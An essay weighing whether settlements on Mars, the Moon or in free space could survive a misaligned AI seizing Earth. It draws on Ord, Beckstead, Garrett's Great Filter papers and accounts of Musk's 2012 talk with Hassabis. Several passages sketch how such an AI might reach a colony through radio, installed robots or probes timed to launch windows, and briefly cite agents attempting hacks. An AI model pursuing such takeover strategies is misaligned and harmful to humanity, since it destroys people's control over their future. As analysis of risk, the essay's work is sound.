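# Could Space Settlements Protect Humanity from an AI Takeover?

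## What a settlement would need to be a refuge from AI

Space settlement means founding permanent human communities beyond Earth. For decades its advocates have presented a Mars colony as an insurance policy or "lifeboat" (Wismayer, *The Mars Delusion*, 2026), usually against an asteroid or human folly. Some of them, including Elon Musk, have extended the argument to artificial intelligence, saying that people on Mars might survive if an AI took over Earth.

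Consider what would happen to a city on Mars after an AI with goals of its own seized control of Earth or killed everyone there. The city's air plant and greenhouses still work, but no more settlers or supplies are coming. Radio signals from Earth can still reach it in about 3 to 22 minutes, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits. Spacecraft sent by the AI might also arrive, since a launch window, the period when the trip from Earth needs the least propellant, opens about every 26 months.

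A city on Mars might survive an AI takeover of Earth, and humanity would carry on from there. Or the AI might reach Mars within a few years at most, through data links, the robots that keep the city running, or spacecraft. Which happens depends on what the city can do without Earth and what the AI could and would do beyond it.

### The terms

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its makers or humanity want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, describes two ways this can happen without anyone designing the AI to be malicious. Developers may give a system a goal that only approximates the one they intended, or the system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. For example, researchers once trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went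 to the old place.

An AI takeover is a misaligned AI gaining lasting control over humanity, or destroying it. Researchers more often write about "loss of control", a looser term. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions of it and found that some leave room for people to regain control, while others imply that this would be impossible or extremely difficult. A takeover is at the permanent end of that range. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people may be numerous and even prosperous but have lost for good any real influence over the direction of civilisation. A takeover could take either form, so a Mars city whose inhabitants live under the AI's direction has not escaped it.

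Experts disagree about how likely an AI takeover is. Some regard human extinction as a plausible outcome, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Smaller failures already happen. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a 2026 paper on putting AI agents in charge of AI research, cites misaligned agents that have tried to hack government websites and outside companies. Someone who thinks a takeover very unlikely can still ask what it would mean for people on Mars.

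A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, including engineering and strategy. A takeover may not require one. Stix and colleagues found that some researchers tie loss of control to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell refers only to a "sufficiently capable machine". The difference matters for Mars because an AI might take over Earth after people had already handed it their networks and factories, yet still be bad at interplanetary engineering, at least for a while.

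An off-world settlement is a permanent human community beyond Earth, on the Moon, on Mars or in a free-space habitat. A free-space habitat is a large structure that orbits the Sun or a planet and rotates to press its inhabitants to the floor in place of gravity. The physicist Gerard O'Neill made the case for such habitats in the 1970s. In *The nutshell kings*, a defence of space settlement, Ćirković (2022) complains that sceptics argue against living on Mars and then reject settlement as a whole, although asteroids, comet nuclei and many convenient orbits remain. The complaint has some force here too, because a free-space habitat could in principle be somewhere less obvious than Mars.

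A "refuge" here means a place whose people would survive a catastrophe that kills or subjugates everyone elsewhere. The literature on disaster shelters uses the word a little differently. *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) describes a refuge as a place especially likely to survive a catastrophe and to aid the recovery that follows. After an AI takeover, there would be no recovery on Earth to aid, and the settlers would be the only free humans left.

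### Conditions for protection

Beckstead treats building a refuge as a bet that a global catastrophe will occur, that the people inside will survive it, and that they will then be able to help civilisation recover when nobody outside could. In a takeover, the last condition is almost certain to hold if they survive, because everyone outside is dead or powerless, so nearly all the difficulty lies in surviving. To survive, the settlement must exist before the takeover and be self-sufficient, and the AI must either be unable to reach it or not try to.

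The settlement would have to exist before a takeover, because an AI that controlled Earth would also control the launch sites, and nobody could then found a colony or flee to one. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) calls for refuges to be continuously occupied for much the same reason: a catastrophe may come at a time that nobody predicted. As of December 2026, there is no off-world settlement. In 2024, Musk predicted "maybe a city in 20 years, but for sure in 30" (quoted by Wismayer). Even on that schedule, a takeover in the next two decades would probably come before the city existed.

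A refuge from an AI takeover would have to be self-sufficient, meaning able to survive indefinitely with no shipments from Earth. Most shelters are built for emergencies that end. Swiss communal bunkers hold four and a half months of food, Beckstead notes, and one American company describes its shelters as good for six months to five years. Similar endurance could be enough for a colony in some disasters. A reader commenting on Rendall's essay *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) points out that a settlement adds security even if it can only outlast a nuclear winter or a pandemic and then send people back to Earth. After a takeover, it could never safely send them back, so a city with ten years of spare parts would survive for only about ten years.

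Survivors on Earth who lose their industry can still breathe, and many can farm, but a city on Mars would depend on machines for its air and would have to be able to replace them, down to the seals and chips. Food is an easier problem. Baum and colleagues consider stockpiles, crops and chemical synthesis, which uses energy more efficiently than crops but may produce unpleasant meals. They also call for a founding population large enough to repopulate a world. It is harder to estimate how many people a complete industrial economy would need, but that number probably determines when a settlement could first count as independent.

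Mars's isolation would protect a settlement well against a plague, but perhaps less well against a misaligned AI. *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, lists the advantages of isolation: spacecraft act as quarantines, communication delays limit the spread of dangerous information, and weapons would have to be interplanetary. Unlike a virus, a misaligned AI could plan around these barriers, for example by waiting for a launch window or using the 22-minute communication delay to improve its messages.

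For this reason Beckstead classes runaway AI, along with alien invasion, as "overkill", meaning that the hostile force is so powerful that it would have little trouble destroying any survivors. Beckstead's article is mostly about shelters on Earth, gives this judgement only a couple of sentences, and assumes that the AI would be hostile. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that because human populations are scattered and depend on different things, an AI that devastated the world's institutions would need some additional mechanism to eliminate everyone who was left. Their argument is about people on Earth, but it also applies to Mars. Anyone who claims that a settlement there would fall needs to explain how the AI would reach it and why it would bother.

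A city on Mars is safe if nothing the AI can send gets through, or if the AI has no use for Mars and no reason to fear the people there. Either condition is enough by itself, but it has to last. An AI that cannot build an interplanetary spacecraft in the year of the takeover could use all of Earth's industry to learn how, and one that has no use for Mars in the first decade may find a use in the fifth.

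### Correlated risk

The usual argument for spreading out is statistical. Suppose, for illustration, that Earth and Mars each face a 10% chance of ruin over some period. If the risks are independent, so that the ruin of one planet doesn't change the other's chances, the chance of losing both is 10% of 10%, or 1%, a tenth of the risk humanity would face on Earth alone.

A risk is correlated when a disaster in one place makes the same disaster more likely in others. In the extreme case, Mars always falls when Earth does. If each planet has a 10% chance of ruin, both then fall in 10% of cases, and the second planet adds no protection. If Mars instead survives 5% of the takeovers of Earth, the chance of losing both planets drops from 10% to 9.5% (95% of 10%).

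| | Both fall | Only Earth falls | Only Mars falls | Neither falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | 1% | 9% | 9% | 81% |
| Mars survives 5% of Earth's falls | 9.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 89.5% |
| Mars always falls with Earth | 10% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

In every row each planet has the same 10% risk. All that changes is how often the two disasters coincide. If *s* is the chance that Mars survives given that Earth has fallen, the rule behind the table is:

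P(both fall) = P(Earth falls) × (1 − *s*)

With independent risks *s* is 90%, and in the middle row it is 5%. The rule doesn't assume independence, and Sienicki and Sienicki use the same one for AI catastrophe, multiplying the chance of the catastrophe by the chance that, once it has happened, humanity fails to avoid a permanent end. The formula doesn't include how safe Mars is in ordinary times, so a city could be superbly protected against dust storms, meteorites and epidemics and still add almost nothing to humanity's protection against an AI.

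In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future, the philosopher Toby Ord accepts that humanity would have a good chance of surviving indefinitely if the number of settlements kept growing and catastrophes struck each one independently. But many risks are correlated. War, disease, tyranny and the permanent adoption of bad values are somewhat more likely to affect one planet if they have affected another. Ord says a few risks are "almost completely correlated", and gives two examples. One is misaligned AI. The other is vacuum collapse, a hypothetical event in which empty space changes to a more stable state and the change spreads outwards, destroying everything it meets. Ord concludes that settling other planets would help by removing the uncorrelated risks, but would fall well short of making humanity safe.

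The pairing with vacuum collapse is open to challenge. A vacuum collapse would spread through space in every direction, whereas an AI would need a way to get to Mars. Rendall argues that for an AI to spread as information there must be "not only a sender, but recipients", and some settlements might refuse to receive its transmissions. A commenter replied that an AI set on killing people would need no receiver, since it is far easier to send an automated probe a long way than to send a colony. Rendall thought that such an attack would take strange motives, and that distance might favour the defenders if they could see the probe coming. Another commenter did not find the motives strange, because an AI that wanted every available resource for computing would have the same reason to attack a distant colony as to clear an inhabited island on Earth. The dispute is over how large an exception Ord's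 "almost" allows, and neither side offers a number.

More settlements would help less than one might expect. Rendall imagines ten around the solar system. If each had an independent 5% chance of surviving a takeover of Earth, at least one would survive in about 40% of takeovers, and the chance of losing everything would drop from 10% to about 6%. But the chances may not be independent. If the 5% is the chance that the AI has no interest in anything beyond Earth, either all ten settlements would survive or none would, and the chance of losing everything would go back to 9.5%. Extra settlements help most when they differ in ways that matter to the AI, for instance if one keeps its links to Earth and another has cut them, or if one is on a planet and another is hard to find.

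The key number is therefore *s*, the chance that Mars survives given that Earth has fallen. This chance depends on the time span. If the AI's first spacecraft reached the city after three years and destroyed it, *s* would be 100% at one year and zero at five. For a refuge, the long-run value matters most. Four later cases each estimate *s* for a different settlement or a different AI: a robot-built Mars city that keeps its links to Earth, a Mars city that has cut them, free-space habitats that try to hide or flee, and an AI whose disaster might not spread beyond Earth.

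## Musk, Hassabis and Thiel on Mars as a backup

The public argument over whether Mars would be safe from AI goes back to 2012, when Demis Hassabis visited Elon Musk at a rocket factory. Musk, who runs SpaceX, wanted to settle Mars so that humanity could survive a disaster on Earth. Hassabis had co-founded DeepMind, then a young company trying to build machines that could learn to think like people. As the story usually goes, Hassabis pointed out that an AI could follow people to Mars, and Musk had no answer.

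The published accounts differ on what Musk feared at the time, and in one of them Hassabis says nothing about an AI reaching Mars.

### The 2012 conversation

Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, heard about the visit from Hassabis, whom he quotes in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023) as saying that he and Musk "hit it off right away" at a conference. Hassabis then went to see the factory, where Musk said he was building rockets to reach Mars because a settlement there might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats, since machines could become superintelligent and might decide to dispose of people. Musk was silent for almost a minute, then concluded that Hassabis might be right.

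In Isaacson's account, the AI never leaves Earth. Musk was listing disasters that a settlement might survive, so adding AI to the list is, if anything, another reason to go. Hassabis may have meant it as an objection that Isaacson shortened, but a reader of this version alone would not guess that anyone had found a flaw in Musk's plan.

The objection is explicit in the version that the investor Peter Thiel told New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025. The blog post *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (New Savanna, 2025) reproduces long passages of the interview. In Thiel's account, Hassabis says he is working on the most important project in the world, a superhuman AI. Musk answers that his own project, making humans an interplanetary species, is the most important. He doesn't mention war or asteroids, and doesn't seem afraid of anything until Hassabis replies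 that "my A.I. will be able to follow you to Mars". Musk then goes quiet.

The New York Times had published its own account in December 2023, and other outlets soon repeated it. In Inquirer Technology's *Elon Musk got warning AI could destroy Mars colony* (2023), which follows a Business Insider report, Hassabis tells Musk that his plan to colonise Mars won't work because of AI. This claim is stronger than Thiel's wording, because an AI able to follow people to Mars might not do so. The News International's *Elon Musk* repeats the detail from The New York Times that Musk was "speechless".

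Maureen Dowd's 2017 Vanity Fair article on Musk differs most from the other accounts on what Musk feared. According to Newser's *Elon Musk Is Quite Frightened of the Robots Taking Over* (2017), Dowd reported that Musk wanted to settle beyond Earth partly to have a "bolt-hole" if AI went rogue. In her article, the danger from AI is Musk's own argument for Mars, while in Isaacson's account it is new to him. The two accounts can both be right if Musk heard the warning in 2012 and had made it part of his case for Mars by 2017. He would then have concluded that people should hurry to Mars because AI might ruin Earth, which is roughly the opposite of what Hassabis intended in Thiel's account.

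Isaacson's version deserves the most weight, because he had spoken to Hassabis and spent a great deal of time with Musk. But he directly quotes only the friendly start of the visit and paraphrases the warning. Thiel was speaking 13 years after the event and called his account "the rough conversation". Hassabis has since spent more than thirty hours talking to Sebastian Mallaby for *The Infinity Machine*, a 2026 biography, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, where Mallaby is a senior fellow. That book is the next place to look for Hassabis's side of the story.

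Isaacson, The New York Times and Thiel agree that Musk fell silent. Musk often does this, so his silence doesn't necessarily mean he had no reply. Isaacson describes another long pause in 2023, which Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink, calls "batch processing", after the way old computers queued up tasks and ran them when they had power to spare. The pause in 2012 shows that Musk took the warning seriously, but it is little evidence of whether he thought the warning defeated the case for Mars.

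### What Musk did about the warning

Musk promptly invested $5 million in DeepMind. Isaacson describes the investment as a way to monitor the company. A few weeks after the conversation, Musk described DeepMind to Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, and began pressing him about the dangers of AI. Page was dismissive. At Musk's birthday party in 2013, Page argued that machines surpassing humans would simply be the next stage of evolution, and accused Musk of bias in favour of his own species.

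In an interview with the American magazine Tablet, released on 1 December 2026, Musk called his quarrel with Page the last straw. According to 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an edited Chinese translation, he told Page that humans must still exist in the future, not just machine consciousness. When Google moved to buy DeepMind, Musk tried and failed to raise the money to stop the sale. In 2015 he co-founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google.

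All of these were attempts to influence AI on Earth. If Musk had thought Mars was a dependable escape, he would have had less reason to make them, so they suggest that he saw a settlement as a second line of defence at best. They don't prove it, since he also had to live on Earth in the meantime, and in 2012 nobody had a rocket that could take settlers to Mars.

By 2023 Musk was saying that AI made Mars more urgent. In March of that year, in Austin, he speculated to Isaacson about how long people had to build a lasting colony on Mars before an AI catastrophe destroyed civilisation on Earth. He wondered whether Twitter, which he had recently bought, deserved so much of his attention, and decided he should spend his time on launching Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, because "getting to Mars is now far more pressing". He added that he also needed to make AI safe, and that this was why he was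 starting an AI company, which he named xAI.

This argument about timing is partly sensible, because a settlement founded after a takeover would be useless. But hurrying only makes sense if a colony founded in time could survive the AI, which Hassabis denies in the later versions of the story. In Isaacson's account of the afternoon, Musk gives no reason why the AI would leave the colony alone.

### Thiel's claim that Musk gave up on Mars

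Thiel says that Musk took until 2024 to absorb the warning Hassabis had given him 12 years before, and that he stopped believing in Mars that year. Using Data's *Elon stopped believing in Mars* quotes the futurist Amy Webb repeating this claim on a technology podcast in July 2025. She also recounted an exchange in which Thiel said he would want to leave the country if Donald Trump lost the election, and Musk told him there was nowhere to go. Webb wondered whether this was when Musk decided to put a quarter of a billion dollars into Trump's campaign.

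Most of what Thiel says about Mars concerns politics rather than escape from a superintelligence. He told Douthat that Mars was "supposed to be a political project", and compared it to the science fiction of Robert Heinlein, in which the Moon becomes a libertarian paradise. Thiel argued that when people think the project through in detail, they realise that "the socialist government will follow you", and so will "the woke A.I." Later in the interview he explained that by "woke" he meant conformist. He worries that a new society on Mars would end up with the politics, and the politically slanted software, that its founders had wanted to leave behind.

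Thiel doesn't seem to expect an AI takeover. In the same interview, as New Savanna reproduces it, he called AI less than "the total transformation of our society". He guessed that it was about as important as the internet was in the late 1990s, and he thought the internet had added perhaps one percentage point a year to economic growth.

The political danger and an AI takeover would also reach Mars in different ways. A government can follow settlers because they are its citizens and depend on its money and ships. A chatbot with opinions Musk dislikes would get there because somebody installed it. The settlers could declare independence or choose other software, and an election on Earth might solve the problem. A misaligned AI that had taken over Earth would not need the settlers' consent, and they could not vote it out. Musk seems to distinguish the two dangers. Isaacson reports that in 2023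 Musk worried that chatbots would become politically indoctrinated, and also feared that self-learning systems might turn hostile to the human species.

Thiel's concern about AI's politics overlaps somewhat with the risk of a takeover, because software that settlers install for ordinary reasons would already be on Mars if it later proved to be misaligned. A city that relied on robots would have a lot of it. Thiel's remark is a useful reminder that people would probably take AI to Mars themselves, whatever its politics.

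Thiel's claim that Musk lost faith in Mars in 2024 is doubtful. Douthat immediately objected that Musk might still believe in Mars but have decided that he had to win some political battles on Earth first. Musk was still publicly predicting in 2024 that there would be a city on Mars within 30 years, though he has commercial reasons to say so as the owner of a rocket company, and Thiel may know what he says in private. In February 2026, Musk announced that SpaceX had shifted to building a city on the Moon first. But according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026), the reason he gave was that a city on the Moon might take less than ten years, and one on Mars more than twenty.

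### Musk's answer in July 2026

On 25 July 2026, Musk replied to a critic on X who had suggested that he had overlooked the chance of Earth's dangers reaching Mars. Basenor's *Musk on Mars* (2026), a news page run by a seller of Tesla accessories, doesn't name the critic but quotes Musk as saying he had "always known that dangers from Earth will also pose dangers to Mars". According to Basenor, Musk argues that the difficulty of travelling between planets lowers the risk. Ships take about six months and can leave only about every 26 months, so anything that comes from Earth has to get through a bottleneck.

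Musk's "always" is hard to reconcile with the story that he was struck speechless in 2012. He could have known all along that a war on Earth might spread to Mars and still have been surprised by the idea that an AI might do the same. Or he may remember himself as more prepared than he was. His current position matters more, and it is more modest than the word "bolt-hole" suggests. He now accepts that the dangers could follow people to Mars and claims only that the journey makes this less likely.

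Basenor's article applies Musk's argument to a pandemic, a rogue AI and a political collapse. The argument is persuasive for a pandemic, because the long voyage works as a quarantine, but much less so for an AI that could send software by radio. The voyage is an obstacle only to an AI that has to send hardware, so the argument is strongest for a settlement that has stopped receiving transmissions from Earth.

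In the same post or the one that accompanied it, Musk credited his interest in Mars to the fall of Rome and Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, in which a galactic empire collapses and a remote outpost shortens the ensuing dark age from 30,000 years to a thousand. They had convinced him that consciousness must extend beyond Earth to avoid "a potentially infinite dark age". A remote outpost is a good answer to an empire's decay, because nobody has to hunt down the people at its edge, and they survive by being far away and keeping their skills. An AI takeover, however, would leave a capable power in charge of Earth, and that power might take an interest in the outpost.

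Two days before those posts, The Economist released an interview in which Musk discussed AI. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript, he predicted that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He said humans were unlikely to still be in control in ten years, and compared them to chimpanzees trying to stay in charge of a much more intelligent species. He didn't think this would necessarily be a disaster. He thought the most likely outcome was "an age of amazing abundance", and he wasn't sure that people should press a stop button even if they had one.

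The interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes, reminded Musk that he had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%, and asked whether he still believed it. Musk, who had already conceded that the risk was "not zero", replied that the universe would eventually cool into a "thin gray soup" anyway, so it was all about the journey. The answer is odd from someone who has offered Mars as protection against this danger, and his practical advice was also about Earth. He wanted rival laboratories to review one another's most advanced models before release, and told Minton Beddoes that the system should start "immediately", Fortune reported.

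Musk's forecasts also conflict with his plan. If people lose control of AI by about 2036 and a city on Mars takes more than twenty years to build from 2026, the city will come at least a decade after they lose control. It might still be built if the AI in charge were friendly or indifferent, but it would exist only with the AI's permission. The lunar city fits his dates better, but it would be only a few days' flight from Earth.

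### Storing knowledge off Earth

In the Tablet interview of December 2026, Musk proposed a backup that needs no settlers. He suggested preserving perhaps all of Earth's knowledge "on the Moon, Mars and in deep space", according to InternetUA's *Ілон Маск хоче створити резервну копію знань людства на Місяці та Марсі* (2026), a Ukrainian report. He feared a new dark age in which people forgot how to make modern technology, just as western Europeans once lost some of the Romans' engineering skills. Perfil's *El curioso plan de Elon Musk para guardar todo el saber humano* (2026) adds that he had in mind durable physical archives, engraved in stone or something similar.

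Unlike a city, an archive needs no air or food, and it could be ready decades sooner. InternetUA finds Musk's history of the Middle Ages simplified, and it points out that digital files are useless to people who have lost the machines and software to read them. Engraving the archive in stone would avoid this problem, but a stone slab holds far less than a disk. Survivors who had forgotten how to build rockets could not fetch anything from Mars, so the archive would also need a way to send them its contents.

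In the interview covered by Коммерсантъ's *Маск назвал угрозы, способные уничтожить человечество* (2026), Musk named three threats to civilisation: natural disasters, a world war and uncontrolled AI. The archive would help with the first two if people survived but lost their books. It would do very little against an AI takeover. If the AI had killed everyone, nobody would be left to read the archive, and if the AI ruled over people, they would not be short of information. The exception is an AI disaster that wrecked industry and then ended, leaving survivors free to rebuild.

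In the same interview, Musk said he expects digital intelligence to exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more. If people captured even a small part of the Sun's energy and used it for computing, he said, the resulting intelligence would be about a quadrillion times that of all human brains combined. Machines on that scale would not fit on Earth and would have to be spread through space, where SpaceX already plans to put AI satellites. An AI running on them would not have far to travel to reach Mars, so Mars might not be far enough away to be safe.

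Musk argued against giving up. Nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, he said, whereas humans are adaptable and resilient, so they should remain as a last safeguard for the machines. In 虎嗅网's translation, however, he is describing resilience to conditions on Earth, which would be of little use on Mars. His favorite future is the one in Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, where people accept the superintelligent AIs that follow them into space, look after them and help them flourish.

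### Delay or protection

Musk and his critics agree on more than the canteen story suggests. He accepts that dangers from Earth could reach Mars. His critics can accept that the journey is long and would protect a settlement from many other disasters. They disagree about how much the journey would hinder an AI that had already taken over Earth.

A long enough delay would protect a settlement from most disasters. A collapsing civilisation, for example, soon stops launching ships. But an AI in control of Earth would still be there after the delay. If it had just missed a launch window, it would wait about 26 months for the next one and its spacecraft would fly for about six more, so on Musk's figures the delay would be less than three years. Distance would protect the settlement for longer only if the AI broke down in the meantime, stopped trying to reach the settlement, or couldn't overcome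 it once it had had time to prepare.

Both sides can agree that *s*, the chance that Mars survives once Earth has fallen, is high in the first months after a takeover, at least for a settlement that the AI can't attack by radio. Musk's argument requires *s* to stay well above zero permanently. On the view that Thiel attributes to Hassabis, an AI that wanted to follow people to Mars would eventually do so, and the distance would only affect when it arrived.

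## Garrett's proposal to spread over several planets before superintelligence

The astronomer Michael Garrett, who directs the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics in Manchester, came to the question of AI and Mars by asking why nobody has found aliens. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), he suggests that civilisations usually build a superintelligence before they spread beyond one planet, and that it destroys them. If he is right, people should settle other worlds as quickly as possible and regulate AI strictly in the meantime.

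### The argument

Astronomers have looked for radio transmissions, laser pulses and waste heat from other civilisations for about sixty years and have found none. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a "Great Filter", which *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) defines as some very unlikely step, or set of steps, on the way to life that spreads across a galaxy. The filter may be behind us, for example if life hardly ever begins. Garrett thinks it may be ahead of us and may be AI.

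Garrett describes two ways AI could end a civilisation. Rival groups might put it into weapons, and its rapid decisions could turn a small conflict into a nuclear war. Or a superintelligence might come to see its makers as a nuisance, because they take up energy and space that it could use for computing. It could then kill them, for instance with an engineered virus.

Garrett argues that both dangers are greatest while a species and its AI share a single planet. If people lived on several planets, AI might ruin one and leave the others, whose inhabitants could learn from the failure. But AI research mainly needs data and computing power, whereas settlers have to contend with the energy needed for space travel, the limits of materials and a hostile environment. Garrett therefore expects that superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, but that self-sustaining settlements would take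 many decades or possibly centuries. He supposes that the same thing happens to every technical civilisation, so that each lasts only 100 to 200 years after it becomes able to communicate by radio.

He then checks this lifetime against the silence, using the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in our galaxy are sending out radio signals at any one time:

N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_t × L

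R\* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p the fraction of them with planets, and n_e the number of suitable planets around each of those stars. The next three terms are the fractions of suitable planets on which life begins, of living planets on which intelligence evolves, and of intelligent species that develop advanced technology. L is the lifetime of a communicating civilisation in years. Astronomers know the first three terms fairly well, and they multiply to about 0.1. Nobody knows the other three, but optimistic astronomers also put their product at about 0.1. This gives:

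N ≈ 0.01 L

In other words, one new civilisation appears every 100 years. If each lasts 100 years, the galaxy usually contains one, and if each lasts 200, it usually contains two. Radio telescopes cover only a small patch of sky at a time, so they could easily have missed one or two.

### What the silence can tell us

The calculation shows that a short lifetime is consistent with the silence, but so are many other assumptions. Garrett mentions that biologists prefer values many orders of magnitude smaller for the middle three terms. If their product were one in a million instead of one in ten, civilisations could last ten million years each and N would still be 1.

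Garrett has since used the same arithmetic to support a happier explanation. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) replaces the lifetime L with a "detection window", the period in which a civilisation's technology is of a kind that our telescopes could notice. The length of the window is:

τ = ln(K_max / K_min) / α

Here K_min is the level of technology at which a civilisation first becomes detectable, K_max is the level at which it has moved on to methods we can't recognise, and α is its rate of technological growth. Garrett assumes that technology improves a millionfold between the two levels, which makes the logarithm about 14. If technology doubles every five years, α is about 0.14 a year and the window lasts about 100 years. Windows of 100 to 200 years again give one or two detectable civilisations, but here a civilisation doesn't have to die out when it disappears from view and may last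 for eons afterwards. In *SETI's blind spot* (2026), Garrett repeats the argument and calculates that a civilisation driven by superintelligence might be visible for less than 20 years.

So the lack of detected alien signals fits AI killing its makers about as well as it fits AI making them too advanced for us to notice. Anyone who feared AI because of the 2024 calculation has less reason to after the 2025 one. AI may still be that dangerous, but the evidence would have to come from studying AI itself.

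### Machines that outlive their makers

Another difficulty with AI as the filter is that an AI that had killed its makers with a virus would still exist and might expand. Lewis made this objection in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015), nine years before Garrett's paper. He quotes Hanson's remark that the disaster ahead "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". Lewis concludes that the more confident someone is that the filter is still ahead, the less they should expect a hostile AI to be the main danger. He adds that AI could be very dangerous without being the filter if intelligent life hardly ever evolves.

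Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) accepts that Garrett's figure of 100 to 200 years may apply to biological civilisations, but asks what happens to the machines that replace them. One reader of the post found it illogical that AI would help with space exploration but never explore space itself. Garrett had already acknowledged that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space and could spread throughout the galaxy. He takes the absence of any such civilisation as further evidence of a filter, but this inference holds only if the filter destroys the machines too.

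Garrett's own figures make this hard to believe. One new civilisation every century adds up to ten million in the past billion years. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026), a probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about ten million years, so nearly all of those civilisations have had time to send machines here, and only one needed to do so. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Wright, Mullan and colleagues, 2014) calls this kind of mistake the "monocultural fallacy", which means applying what might be true of one alien culture to every culture of every species for the whole history of the galaxy. Garrett's claim that superintelligence comes before settlement has the same weakness, because a species with low gravity and a habitable world nearby might well have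 settled that world before inventing the computer.

Two replies try to explain the missing machines. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, thinks machines never become conscious and remain tools that stop working once their makers die out. If that were true, a Mars settlement would only have to wait for the AI on Earth to stop working. But Dougan infers this from the same silence he wants to explain, and a probe wouldn't need to be conscious to mine an asteroid and build another probe.

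Ivliev, responding to Garrett, places the filter later, just before a civilisation can run and extend an industry away from its home planet with little help from living beings. He guesses that this is 50 to 200 years away for humanity, but admits that the figure is only a rule of thumb. After that point, he argues, almost any civilisation would find it worth sending out at least a few small probes as backups, and these might be too quiet for us to notice. This somewhat weakens the objection to Garrett, because our failure to detect anything would not rule out a galaxy with a few such probes in it.

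The silence is mildly reassuring for someone deciding whether to move to Mars, because it is evidence against the worst case, in which AIs kill their makers and then spread conspicuously from star to star. It is much weaker evidence against an AI that would cross to the next planet and stop there, or against a war that destroyed the AI along with everyone on Earth. A self-sufficient settlement would have a good chance of surviving such a war, because nothing would be left on Earth to pursue it.

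### Failures that can travel

Garrett's advice to spread out depends on whether a failure on one planet would stay there, not on aliens. He writes that if one world falls, others "may survive", but he gives no mechanism that would confine a superintelligence to one planet. Whether other worlds would survive a misaligned AI is the central question, since this is the kind of correlated risk that Ord thought might defeat the case for settlement.

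If Mars also develops advanced AI, the risk to humanity depends heavily on whether an AI that takes over one planet spreads to the other. Suppose each planet has an independent 10% chance of an AI takeover. If the AI always stays on its own planet, the chance of losing both is 1%. If it always spreads, humanity loses both planets when either is taken over, and the chance of that is 19%, nearly twice the 10% that people would face if they had all stayed on Earth. With ten worlds and an AI that always spreads, the chance of losing them all would be about 65%.

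Garrett recommends that settlements experiment with AI, so this is a real objection to his plan. A settlement that ran only software its residents understood well would avoid the extra risk, but Earth's AI could still threaten it.

The survivors on Mars might also find it difficult to learn from the failure, because the AI would still be running Earth and could be studying them. They might still learn something useful, such as which model had seized Earth. If the city had a copy of that model, a warning could give the engineers time to switch it off, provided the copy had not already acted.

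A commenter on Centauri Dreams argued that "space flight is no answer", because machines don't have to limit their acceleration for the sake of passengers and would reach a colony before the colonists did. This reason is weak because a ship to Mars coasts for most of its six-month trip, so a gentler launch adds very little time. The conclusion is easier to defend for software, which can be transmitted at the speed of light.

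### The race between AI and settlement

Garrett's view on which is likely to come first, superintelligence or settlements on several planets, is much better supported. In 2016 Musk suggested that SpaceX could land on Mars by 2018, and he later moved the date to 2022, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon*. In 2025 SpaceX planned to send five uncrewed Starships carrying Tesla's robots to Mars in 2026, but several Starships failed catastrophically in test flights. When Musk put the Moon first in February 2026, he said that SpaceX would resume its work towards Mars in five to seven years.

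By December Musk was more hopeful. Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026) reports that he now hopes to land an uncrewed Starship on Mars in five to six years, which would be 2031 or 2032. The target date for the first landing has therefore slipped by 13 or 14 years in the ten years since 2016.

Musk also has ambitious plans for the Moon, where SpaceX hopes to land in late 2028. Folk (2026) reports in *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna* that Musk hopes to take up to tens of thousands of people to a lunar base within ten years. Musk conceded that this was a rather outrageous number, given that only about a dozen people have ever been on the Moon.

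The forecasts for AI are much shorter. Garrett wrote in 2025 that AI might match human abilities before the end of the decade. In July 2026, Musk forecast superhuman AI within five years, which is roughly when he hopes to land the first empty Starship on Mars. His Mars city would follow some 15 years later at the earliest, and even the lunar city would come after superhuman AI if his forecast is right.

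Musk's dates for AI may be as doubtful as his dates for Mars. But for the Mars city to come first, AI would have to arrive at least 15 years later than he forecasts while the city stayed on schedule. It is especially hard to believe that the city would stay on schedule.

A superintelligence might behave well for decades, or wait before trying to take over, and in that time it could be very good at building cities. Garrett calls it ironic that AI is likely to be a key tool in making people a multiplanetary species. Settlers could then have their refuge sooner, but they would rely on the AI's designs, and perhaps its robots, for protection against the AI.

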